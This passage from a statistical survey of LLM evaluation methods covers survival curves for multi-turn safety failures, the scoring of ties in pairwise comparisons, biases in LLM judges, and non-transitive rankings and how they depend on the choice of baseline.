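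The paper also reports a median time to failure of about 17 steps. This can't be the median of the pooled survival curve, because only 17.6% of runs failed and the curve never comes near 50%. The text describes it as the median among runs that failed, but that conflicts with the reported restricted mean of 16.47 steps. If half of the failures came at step 17 or later, the average run would last more than 17 steps, even if all the other failures came at the very start.

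The figure is most likely an average of medians. The study had 512 combinations of model and condition, and its more precise value, 16.98, cannot be a median of whole-numbered steps. In most combinations the majority of agents presumably waited to the end, so the median would be the final step, while a few combinations with early failures would pull the average down to 17. The same kind of averaging may explain the 17.6%, since the 14,025 recorded failures are 16.6% of all runs. About a third of the failures came at the first step, so a reader who took 17 steps as the typical time to failure would wrongly conclude that failures come late.

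Taking the marshmallow also may not count as a failure, since the rules allowed it. At any given step, the odds of taking it were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for those with an adult persona, so some of the child-persona agents may have taken it because they were acting like children.

### What the first failure leaves out

A survival curve describes only the first failure in each conversation. Suppose a model gives a vague hint at turn 2 and full instructions for making a weapon at turn 6. The curve records a failure at turn 2, as it would if the model had refused everything afterwards. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing a separate curve for each level of severity. The threshold sweep by Hu and colleagues comes close to this, although part of their scale measures tone. They also report the average score of the worst reply in each dialogue, which rose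 from −1.23 to 1.31 for the smaller model.

Models can also recover. In Jamil and Schmitt's study, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2 had a safe one at turn 3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe advice at some point in 49.0% of conversations, but at the last turn in only 21.4%. Jamil and Schmitt argue that a later refusal can't take back advice the user has already read. This is a good reason to count the first failure when the information itself is harmful, but a weaker one for mistakes the model can fix, such as a wrong answer it corrects before the user relies on it.

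### Unequal turns and the choice of horizon

Some messages are much harder to handle than others, so turns are not equivalent units of time. Of Jamil and Schmitt's conversations that began safely, 79.9% had an unsafe reply at turn 2 when the user asked what other people in the same situation take, compared with 21.5% when the user asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy. A rise in the hazard at some turn may therefore reflect the script more than the length of the conversation.

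The order of the messages can decide which method looks better. Suppose P's failures are due entirely to the first message and Q's to the ninth, and the tester reverses the order. P's failures now come at turn 10 and Q's at turn 2. Their final failure rates are still 30% and 40%, but P's restricted mean is now 9.7 failure-free turns and Q's is only 6.4, so P now looks better on that measure too. A tester who wants to measure endurance should vary the order of the messages. If the attacker adapts to the model, however, there is no fixed order to vary, and turn 5 may be a harder test for one method than for another.

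Differences between conversations can also create a misleading trend. Suppose that half of the scripts have a 50% chance of failure at every turn and the other half have none. The pooled hazard is 25% at turn 1, 17% at turn 2 and 10% at turn 3. It falls only because the difficult conversations drop out first, which makes the model seem to become more resistant even though the hazard on each script is constant. Something similar may have happened in the marshmallow study, where the early burst of failures largely disappeared when the researchers removed the personas.

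Research on AI agents has the same problem with tasks of different lengths. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Later analyses pointed to a falling hazard, and Ord gave up the claim that it is constant. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curves used in this debate can't show whether the hazard falls within each task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curves even if that hazard is constant or rising. Running each task several times helps because it shows how far the failures are concentrated in the same tasks.

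Zhao also found that the difficulty of a step can depend on how long the whole task is. In four experiments with two open models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in the short and long tasks. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read at the start, so it may be smaller in a conversation, where the model can't see later messages yet.

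The choice of horizon also affects the comparison. If the test of P and Q had stopped at turn 8, Q would have had no failures. If it had continued past turn 10 with no further failures, P would have caught up on the restricted mean at turn 32, when both methods would average 22.4 failure-free turns. To choose between these horizons, the tester needs to know how long real conversations last. P fails in 30% of conversations of any length, and Q fails in 40% of those that reach turn 9. If the length of a conversation is unrelated to its risk, Q has fewer failures overall when fewer than three quarters of conversations reach turn 9.

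## What a tie should count for

Judges often call a comparison a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, and about 30–40% of the comparisons in each were ties. Changing how a win rate counts ties can change which method ranks first.

### The rules in use

A common rule counts a tie as half a win for each side. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses it, as do Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) applies it to both win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths. Other researchers drop ties, or divide strict wins by all comparisons, including ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, subtract the share of losses from the share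 of wins. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists another option, giving each side a full win.

Suppose two methods are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts. Method U wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, and method V wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. In the table, *w*, *l* and *t* are the shares of wins, losses and ties.

| Rule | Calculation | U | V |
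|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wins | *w* | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Half a win for each side | *w* + *t*/2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ties dropped | *w*/(*w* + *l*) | **0.75** | 0.625 |
| Wins minus losses | *w* − *l* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A full win for each side | (*w* + *t*)/(1 + *t*) | 0.56 | **0.58** |

Counting only strict wins favors V, dropping ties favors U, and counting each tie as half a win gives the two methods equal scores. The win rate minus the loss rate always ranks methods in the same order as half credit, because it equals twice the half-credit win rate minus one.

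The rules disagree here because U ties three times as often as V. If *p* is the win rate with ties dropped, the half-credit win rate is

$$w+\frac{t}{2}=\frac12+(1-t)\left(p-\frac12\right)$$

Ties therefore pull the half-credit rate toward 50%. U's lead over the baseline shrinks from 25 points to 10, and V's from 12.5 to 10. If all methods tie equally often, every rule in the table ranks them in the same order. Every rule also picks the same winner in a direct match between two methods, namely the one with more wins than losses. The rankings can differ when researchers compare methods through a common baseline or average over several rivals. When researchers pool different groups of prompts, dropping ties can reverse a result because it changes how much each group contributes.

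### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Researchers can also extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties. Rao and Kupper proposed one extension in 1967 and Davidson another in 1970. Write *π<sub>i</sub>* for *e* raised to the power of competitor *i*'s strength *s<sub>i</sub>*, and let *ν* control how common ties are. The Rao–Kupper model is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\nu\pi_j},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

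and the Davidson model is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{Z},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{Z},\qquad\text{where }Z=\pi_i+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}+\pi_j$$

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge perceives the difference between two competitors with random error and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, ln *ν*. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson instead wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay at *π<sub>i</sub>*/*π<sub>j</sub>*, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a condition the Rao–Kupper model does not meet.

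Under both models, a tie is evidence that the competitors are close in strength. If *ν* is 2 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model, both models predict that equal competitors tie a third of the time. When *π<sub>i</sub>* is nine times *π<sub>j</sub>*, the share of ties falls to 13% under Rao–Kupper and 23% under Davidson.

The models differ in how strongly a tie pulls the estimated strengths together. The formulas above imply that

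$$P(\text{tie})=(\nu^2-1)\,P(i\text{ beats }j)\,P(j\text{ beats }i)\quad\text{(Rao–Kupper)}$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\nu\sqrt{P(i\text{ beats }j)\,P(j\text{ beats }i)}\quad\text{(Davidson)}$$

For a given *ν*, a tie affects the estimated strengths like a full win for each side in the Rao–Kupper model and like half a win for each side in the Davidson model. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that, when all pairs meet equally often, the Davidson model so ranks competitors in the same order as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

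Fitting the models to U and V gives these strengths relative to the baseline:

| Model | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, one *ν* for both methods | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Rao–Kupper, one *ν* for both methods | 0.43 | **0.57** |
| Davidson, separate *ν* | **1.10** | 0.51 |
| Rao–Kupper, separate *ν* | **0.67** | 0.42 |

When all methods share one *ν*, U's many ties pull its estimated strength toward the baseline's. When each method has its own *ν*, that parameter can account for the ties as a general tendency to tie, and U comes out ahead. The strengths in Davidson's model then depend only on the ratio of wins to losses, so the ranking is the same as with ties dropped. A researcher who models ties therefore still has to decide whether U's ties are evidence that it is close to the baseline.

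*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well these models fit about 1.4 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single *ν* for all pairs, both models predicted ties poorly, with a typical error of 104 ties per pair for Rao–Kupper and 110 for Davidson, about twice the error for wins. The paper then gave each chatbot its own tie parameters and combined them to get a *ν* for each pair. With 20 parameters per chatbot, the error fell to 17 for both models.

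Much of that improvement was overfitting. When Ameli and colleagues held back a tenth of the votes for testing, the error for ties was 67 for the single-parameter Rao–Kupper model, 32 with ten parameters per chatbot and 66 with twenty. The Davidson model followed the same pattern. These results show that ties depend on more than the gap in strength, but not why particular chatbots tie more often.

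The choice of statistical model hardly changed the ranking. Across 30 variants, including Bradley–Terry models with ties dropped or split, no two rankings disagreed on more than about 2% of the pairs of chatbots. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that removing ties had little effect. The rankings stayed the same on three datasets, and on a fourth, two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places. Tie handling probably matters less on large leaderboards because each model meets many rivals of very different strength. It is more likely to change the ranking in a study that compares a few similar methods against one baseline.

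The tie rule has more effect on estimated odds. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* warns that splitting ties can work well for estimating strengths but not for estimating probabilities. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, give an example from 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Different versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when voters chose between versions, their choices were more lopsided than the Bradley-Terry model predicted. The log-odds of a win were 1.37 times the predicted value when ties were dropped, and 1.19 times when they were split.

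Alignment methods applied to the same starting model may also produce near-copies, which could tie on many prompts and still differ consistently on the rest. Splitting the ties would then make the difference look smaller than it is on the remaining prompts, and dropping the ties would hide how few of those prompts there are.

### Whether a draw shows equal strength

Tang and colleagues questioned the assumption that a draw means two models are equally good. They studied rating systems that update after every vote, such as Elo, which was developed for chess. Elo changes a model's rating *r* by

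$$r_{\text{new}}=r+K(y-E)$$

where *E* is the score that the current ratings predict, *K* sets the size of the change, and *y* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A model with an expected score of 0.7 loses 0.2*K* points if it draws, and its opponent gains the same amount. Every draw therefore moves the two ratings closer together.

The researchers used 106,000 votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that process images. They went through each set in order, used the current ratings to predict each result as a win, loss or draw, and then updated the ratings. They compared this procedure with one that left the ratings unchanged after a draw. They still included draws when measuring the accuracy of the predictions.

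Ignoring draws when updating ratings raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The paper reports a relative gain of 1–3%. The average gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of updates at random did not help, so the gain did not come from making fewer updates.

To find out what causes draws, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Many models can answer an easy question well, and an objective question often has one right answer that both models give. Draws were almost unrelated to the gap between the two models' ratings, though they were slightly less common in the tenth of votes with the largest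 gaps. This fits poorly with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which both predict more ties between language models of similar strength.

Better prediction does not settle what a tie should count for. The gains are small in absolute terms, such as a rise in Elo's accuracy from 43.9% to 45.0% on the search agents. A developer choosing a method also has a different goal from a forecaster. If a new method ties with the old one on 60% of prompts, the developer needs to know that most users would see no improvement, even if those ties do not help predict the next vote.

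The study also either ignored all draws or counted them all. If easy questions cause many draws, a draw may be good evidence that two models are equally capable only when the question is hard. Tang and colleagues recommend taking the question into account when updating ratings. When every method in a study answers the same prompts, easy prompts may raise all the tie rates by a similar amount, and how ties are counted then makes little difference to the ranking.

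### Ties created by the judging procedure

A match can end in a tie even when the judge never calls the two responses equal. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 judged every pair of texts in both orders and could call them about equally good. It did so in only 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of the matches ended in a tie because it picked different winners in the two orders. It preferred the text it saw first 58.1% of the time.

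Researchers who discard a pair with contradictory verdicts are in effect dropping a tie. *LaoBench* instead averages the two verdicts, so a contradiction counts as half a win. It also records a tie if the judge twice fails to give a readable answer, which mixes technical failures with real judgments of equality.

Swapping the order of the responses catches only some of a judge's guesses. If a judge can't tell two responses apart and picks one at random each time, its two verdicts will agree half the time, and when they do, the pair will count as a clear win for one side. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed itself on 51.3% of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders, so its consistent verdicts were hardly better than coin tosses. The paper also counts how often a judge answers "equal" in both orders. A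 judge that always did so would never contradict itself but would be useless for ranking.

A judge can also give different verdicts when the order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges ten times on the same pairs of responses, with a tie as one of the options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 76–82% of the pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5%. If a verdict changes once when the order is swapped, the cause may therefore be ordinary variation rather than a preference for one position. Researchers can separate the two by repeating the comparison several times in each order.

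When judges score responses separately, a coarse scale creates ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. On a matched set of pairs, asking the judge which response was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The effective rate of choosing the better response rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, so many of the ties had hidden differences in quality.

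Instructions meant to make a judge fairer can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on pairs of responses with the same correct final answer. One response gave complete reasoning, while the other left out a step but displayed citations. Two people independently preferred the complete response in 91 of 100 pairs. As the researchers told the judges more firmly to ignore citations, the judges stopped choosing the weaker response but increasingly called a tie. When one answer was wrong, they still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, so a test of correctness alone would have missed the problem.

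Zhao and colleagues largely solved the problem by having a model remove the citation formatting, but keep the reasoning, before the judge compared the responses. The judges then chose the complete response in 96.5–100% of cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a tie can mean that two responses are equivalent, that they are too close for people to agree on, or that the judge has missed a difference people can see. Half credit is reasonable for equivalent responses, but it underrates the better method when the judge has missed a real difference.

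### Pairs that are equally right or wrong

On questions with a known answer, two responses are often both right or both wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that such pairs made up almost 60% of the comparisons on five benchmarks. Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had judge models choose which of two answers was more likely to be correct, without allowing ties.

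Suppose instead that the judge calls a tie whenever two answers are equally correct. If the baseline answers 40 of the 100 questions correctly, U gains 30 correct answers and loses 10, while V gains 50 and loses 30, so both answer 60 correctly. Half credit and wins minus losses rank them as equal, which is right if the purpose is to compare accuracy. Dropping ties would put U first and strict wins would put V first, although neither is more accurate.

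In Remeli and Hardt's study, forced choices between two right answers or two wrong ones still contained some information about accuracy. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all the comparisons put about 10% of model pairs in the wrong order. Using only comparisons where both answers were right or both were wrong raised this to 16%, still far below the 50% expected by chance. Using only comparisons with exactly one right answer worked best on some benchmarks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for instance, it reduced the share of model pairs in the wrong order from 7.4% to 3.4%.

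Part of the explanation is that less accurate models more often repeated themselves after giving their answer, and the judges tended to choose answers without repetition. Remeli and Hardt tested this by adding repetition to one of two answers, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the probability that o3 chose answer A fell from 0.65 to 0.29 with repetition added to A, and rose to 0.81 with repetition added to B. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

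These forced choices are useful for ranking accuracy only while repetition is correlated with accuracy. An alignment method that stopped a model from repeating itself could win many more comparisons without answering any more questions correctly. Those wins would be legitimate in a study of overall quality, since people also dislike repetition, but misleading in a study of accuracy. Forcing a choice between equally good answers may also contribute to cycles in which no method beats all the others.

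On safety tests, a method gets the same half credit for a tie between two harmful responses as for a tie between two safe ones, so researchers also have to report how often each method's responses are harmful.

### Evidence for choosing a rule

Giving ties half credit assumes that a more discerning judge would split the tied pairs evenly between wins and losses. Dropping ties assumes that the judge would split them in the same proportion as the decided pairs, much as the Kaplan–Meier estimator treats conversations that were cut short. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving a sample of the ties to several people or to a better judge. U's win rate is 0.60 if its 60 ties split 30 to 30, and 0.75 if they split 45 to 15.

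Counting only strict wins makes sense if a method is worth adopting only when it clearly improves on the baseline, and if a loss does no more harm than a tie. A researcher who uses this rule needs evidence for both conditions. In safety work, a loss may mean that the new method produced a harmful response where the baseline produced a safe one. If each loss does twice as much harm as a win does good, U's 30 wins and 10 losses are worth a net 10 points, and V's 50 wins and 30 losses are worth −10. A researcher who uses wins minus losses or half credit needs evidence that gains and losses are about equally important.

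A model of ties should predict how often new pairs will tie, not just fit the pairs it was trained on. Using one *ν* for every pair also requires evidence that ties become more common as competitors get closer in strength, and Tang and colleagues found little sign of that in their data. Using a separate *ν* for each pair does not require that evidence, but it does require enough comparisons of each pair to estimate *ν*, and under Davidson's model the resulting strengths do not depend on how often each pair tied.

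## Whether the methods have a single order

Suppose that three methods each produce one of three equally likely scores. Method K scores 2, 4 or 9, method L scores 1, 6 or 8, and method M scores 3, 5 or 7, so each has a mean of 5. There are nine equally likely pairings of a K score with an L score, and K's is higher in five of them. Its 9 beats all three of L's scores, and its 2 and 4 each beat L's 1. By the same count, L beats M in five of nine pairings and M beats K in five of nine. More often than not, therefore, K beats L, L beats M, and M beats K.

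No ranking can place every method above the ones it usually beats. Each method's mean win rate is exactly 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% chance of winning for each method in every pairing. Statistics computed separately for each method can still produce an order, but the order depends on the statistic. Ranking by median puts L first (6, against 5 for M and 4 for K), while ranking by lowest score puts M first (3, against 2 for K and 1 for L).

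### Where cycles come from

The judge in this example is consistent, since a response scored 7 always beats one scored 6. The cycle comes from how each method's scores are distributed, so collecting more responses would only confirm it.

An inconsistent judge can create a cycle among three fixed responses by preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The cause may be random error, a bias toward responses shown in one position, or a change of criteria from one comparison to the next.

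People who disagree can also create a cycle, even if each of them is consistent. Suppose that the nine scores above come from three equally large groups of people:

| | K | L | M | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | K, L, M |
| Group 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | L, M, K |
| Group 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | M, K, L |

Two of the three groups prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The same cycle would appear if the rows were three prompts judged by one person. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the subject to Condorcet, who studied majority preferences in the eighteenth century.

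Researchers can separate these causes by changing what they repeat. If the same judge contradicts itself on the same three responses, the judge is inconsistent, and averaging more verdicts will reduce the random part of that inconsistency. If the cycle appears only across new responses, it comes from the spread in quality among each method's responses. To detect disagreement between people, researchers need several verdicts from each person. Averaging more verdicts won't remove a cycle caused by spread or disagreement.

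### Xu and colleagues' experiment

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used existing responses from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They ran the comparison for each pair of responses twice in each order, recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each choice, and averaged the four results.

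Non-transitivity is hard if no single order of three responses fits the judge's verdicts, and soft if the judge's preference probabilities differ from those that a Bradley–Terry model would predict. For example, if the model predicts that X beats Z with probability 0.99 but the judge prefers X with probability only 0.6, the violation is soft but not hard.

The table shows the share of instructions with a hard violation for four sets of three models. In the columns with a tie band, a preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, so a judge also breaks the order if, say, it rates X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but prefers X to Z.

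| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Two close ones far ahead of one | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looked far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo with the tie band, but without it most of the violations disappeared and neither judge was clearly better. Outright cycles were therefore rare for both, whereas a judge that picked every winner by coin toss would produce one for a quarter of instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was still much worse on soft violations, with or without the band.

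Position bias accounted for much of the problem. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the order in which the responses were shown changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that bias is not the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo's preferences also failed to form a consistent order on some instructions where position made no difference. But for the three close models, only 1 of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 violations occurred on such an instruction, which is weak evidence for a second cause. These instructions probably also have the clearest differences in quality, so they would have few violations anyway.

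GPT-4-Turbo produced 17–44% fewer violations when it judged each pair in both orders than when it judged them in a random order. Asking it to reason before answering had mixed effects on its consistency. Its preferences became less sensitive to position, but the number of violations for the close models rose from 68 to 153.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no hard cycle among the 20 models. A hard cycle appeared when they used a single verdict for each comparison, with the two responses shown in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat then beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

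Soft violations remained even after the order was balanced. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the 20 competitors, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. On a single scale, two equally strong models should do equally well against a third, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. GPT-4-Turbo would therefore rank above GPT-4o on a leaderboard with Claude 3 Opus as its baseline, even though the two tied when compared directly.

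Xu and colleagues then ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline. Only four of the 20 models had the same rank every time. On average, 61% of models kept their rank from one ranking to another. These figures probably overstate the effect of non-transitivity. Each baseline gives a different set of noisy win rates, so models of similar strength would sometimes swap places even with a perfectly transitive judge. Keeping the same rank in all 20 lists is also a strict test, because one model that moves up three places pushes three others down.

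A round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, avoids having to choose a baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results of such a tournament and compared the ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena. With a correction for response length, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 82.1% for the usual AlpacaEval ranking and 86.3% for the tournament ranking. For 20 models, this means that 17 and 13 of the 190 pairs, respectively, were in a different order from the human ranking. The length correction made a larger difference, since without it the counts were 35 and 30.

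The full tournament requires 190 pairings instead of 19. To add a model with fewer pairings, Xu and colleagues match it mainly against models close to its current estimated strength, so the number of pairings for each added model grows with the logarithm of the number of models. This gave almost the same agreement with human rankings as the full tournament.

### Newer judges

Xu and colleagues' judges date from 2023. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in an easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a hard set. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, which made 30 verdicts per question. The researchers then counted the minimum number of verdicts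 that would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

On the hard set, the count was 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat, compared with 1.09 and 2.16 on the easy set. Nearly all of the hard-set count comes from verdicts that conflicted when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 25% of the 15 hard pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and resolving each conflict requires changing at least one verdict. That leaves 0.33 of the 4.08 for any other contradiction. The same calculation leaves 0.16 for GPT-5-Chat. The judges' verdicts on similar answers often depend on the order shown, but there is little evidence of cycles that would remain after averaging over both orders.

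Human verdicts on a sample of 50 questions had more contradictions left over. Order conflicts explain 4.98 of the hard set's count of 6.52. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the remaining 1.54 could come from disagreement between people as well as from inconsistency within one person.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted outright cycles separately from violations that involve ties. Their six judges, from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families, compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Outright cycles appeared in 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets. Violations in which two pairs tied and the third did not were much more common, at 3.6–29.3%.

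That kind of violation can occur even if quality lies on a single scale. If three texts have qualities of 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 and a judge can't detect differences below 0.5, the judge will call both neighbouring pairs ties but still prefer the best text to the worst. Gemma-3-4B had the most violations, but its rankings agreed with the human ones about as well as those of GPT-5.4-nano, which had far fewer. Brocai and Becker conclude that non-transitivity is a weak guide to a judge's accuracy. They had only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. They also ranked texts written by people, so cycles could be more common when the comparison is between language models.

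In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) found that cycles were associated with ranking errors. GPT-5 compared 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, each in five wordings. Versions of a question that produced more cycles of three or four models tended to give rankings further from a public human leaderboard. Selecting from the half of the versions with the fewest cycles reduced the average distance to that leaderboard from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. This selection helped in five of the eight categories.

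Removing questions with many cycles is reasonable if the judge's errors cause the cycles. If the models really have different strengths on those questions, removing them discards evidence against a single ranking and makes the models look easier to rank than they are. Huang and colleagues accept that in that case a ranking can only be an approximation.

### Baselines, rivals and the Bradley–Terry model

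A ranking can depend on which other methods a study includes, even without a cycle. Suppose that method R beats method W in 55% of comparisons and a third method, N, in 60%, while W beats N in 80%. The head-to-head results give the order R, W, N. But if the methods are ranked by their win rate against N as the baseline, W comes first with 80% and R second with 60%.

As in the ten-prompt example, a method's mean win rate also depends on which other methods are in the study, and here adding one reverses the order. With only R and W, R leads by 0.55 to 0.45. With N added, R's mean win rate is (0.55 + 0.60)/2 = 0.575 and W's is (0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.625, so W leads. Adding more methods like N would increase W's lead, while adding methods that R beats easily and W does not would put R ahead again.

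To have the same order under every baseline, the methods must satisfy

$$P(X\text{ beats }Y)\ge\tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(X\text{ beats }Z)\ge P(Y\text{ beats }Z)\text{ for every }Z$$

This condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. It is stricter than ruling out cycles but weaker than the Bradley–Terry model, which also fixes the exact win rates. If it holds, a method that wins a head-to-head match can't have a lower mean win rate than its opponent, whichever rivals are in the study.

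A Bradley–Terry model fitted to R, W and N, with equal numbers of comparisons, also puts W first. It gives no sign that R wins their direct match:

| Result | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R beats W | 55% | 46.5% | +8.5 |
| W beats N | 80% | 71.5% | +8.5 |
| N beats R | 40% | 31.5% | +8.5 |

The fitted model reproduces each method's total number of wins but is off by 8.5 points on every pairing. With three methods that meet equally often, the errors always form this kind of cycle, because each method's errors against the other two must cancel out. A leaderboard that publishes only the strengths does not show the cycle, and adding confidence intervals would not reveal it, since they reflect only sampling error.

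In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to measure how much a model's rank depends on which other models are included. For each family of models, such as Claude or Llama, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with and without that family's comparisons and checked whether the remaining models changed places. Including a family moved other models by up to four places. For example, the presence of other Gemma models raised a version of Gemma trained with SimPO, a form of preference optimization, by two places.

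Removing a family also removes data, which can reorder close models by chance. To check for this, Fleisig and colleagues removed equal numbers of comparisons at random, which explained only some of the movement. For 38% of the models, including or removing a single rival made a larger difference than random removal did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took part in the most comparisons, had the strongest effect and raised six models by one to three places.

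Alignment studies usually compare a few methods with one baseline, so the choice of baseline matters more for them than the choice of pool. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2.0. The choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did. The best and worst models, which researchers often choose, made poor baselines. This is probably partly because almost every model loses to the best one and beats the worst one, so the win rates are bunched together and a small error can change the order. A mid-strength baseline would reduce that problem but would not remove real non-transitivity.

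### Other ways to combine comparisons

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, offers several alternatives. Under one of these, pairwise majority, a method ranks above another if it wins their direct match. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* notes that the result for any two methods under this rule does not depend on the other methods in the pool, but that the results can form a cycle. R would rank first, while K, L and M would have no order. The paper also finds an advantage for mean win rate. A developer who trains a model for particular tasks has to improve on many of them to raise the model's rank, whereas large gains on a few tasks can raise a mean score.

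*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats each rule as a separate quantity to estimate, defined directly from the probabilities that one model beats another on a given prompt. Its estimates and confidence intervals do not require the Bradley–Terry formula to be true. The researcher can choose a mean win rate, a score called Rank Centrality, or a Bradley–Terry score, which then describes the formula's closest fit to the data.

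Rank Centrality scores methods using a random walk between them. At each step, the walk moves to a rival with a probability proportional to how often that rival beats the current method. A method's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. Beating a strong method counts for more than beating a weak one, because the walk is on the strong method more often.

| Rule | R | W | N |
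|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matches won | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Mean win rate | 0.575 | **0.625** | 0.300 |
| Rank Centrality | **0.375** | 0.354 | 0.271 |

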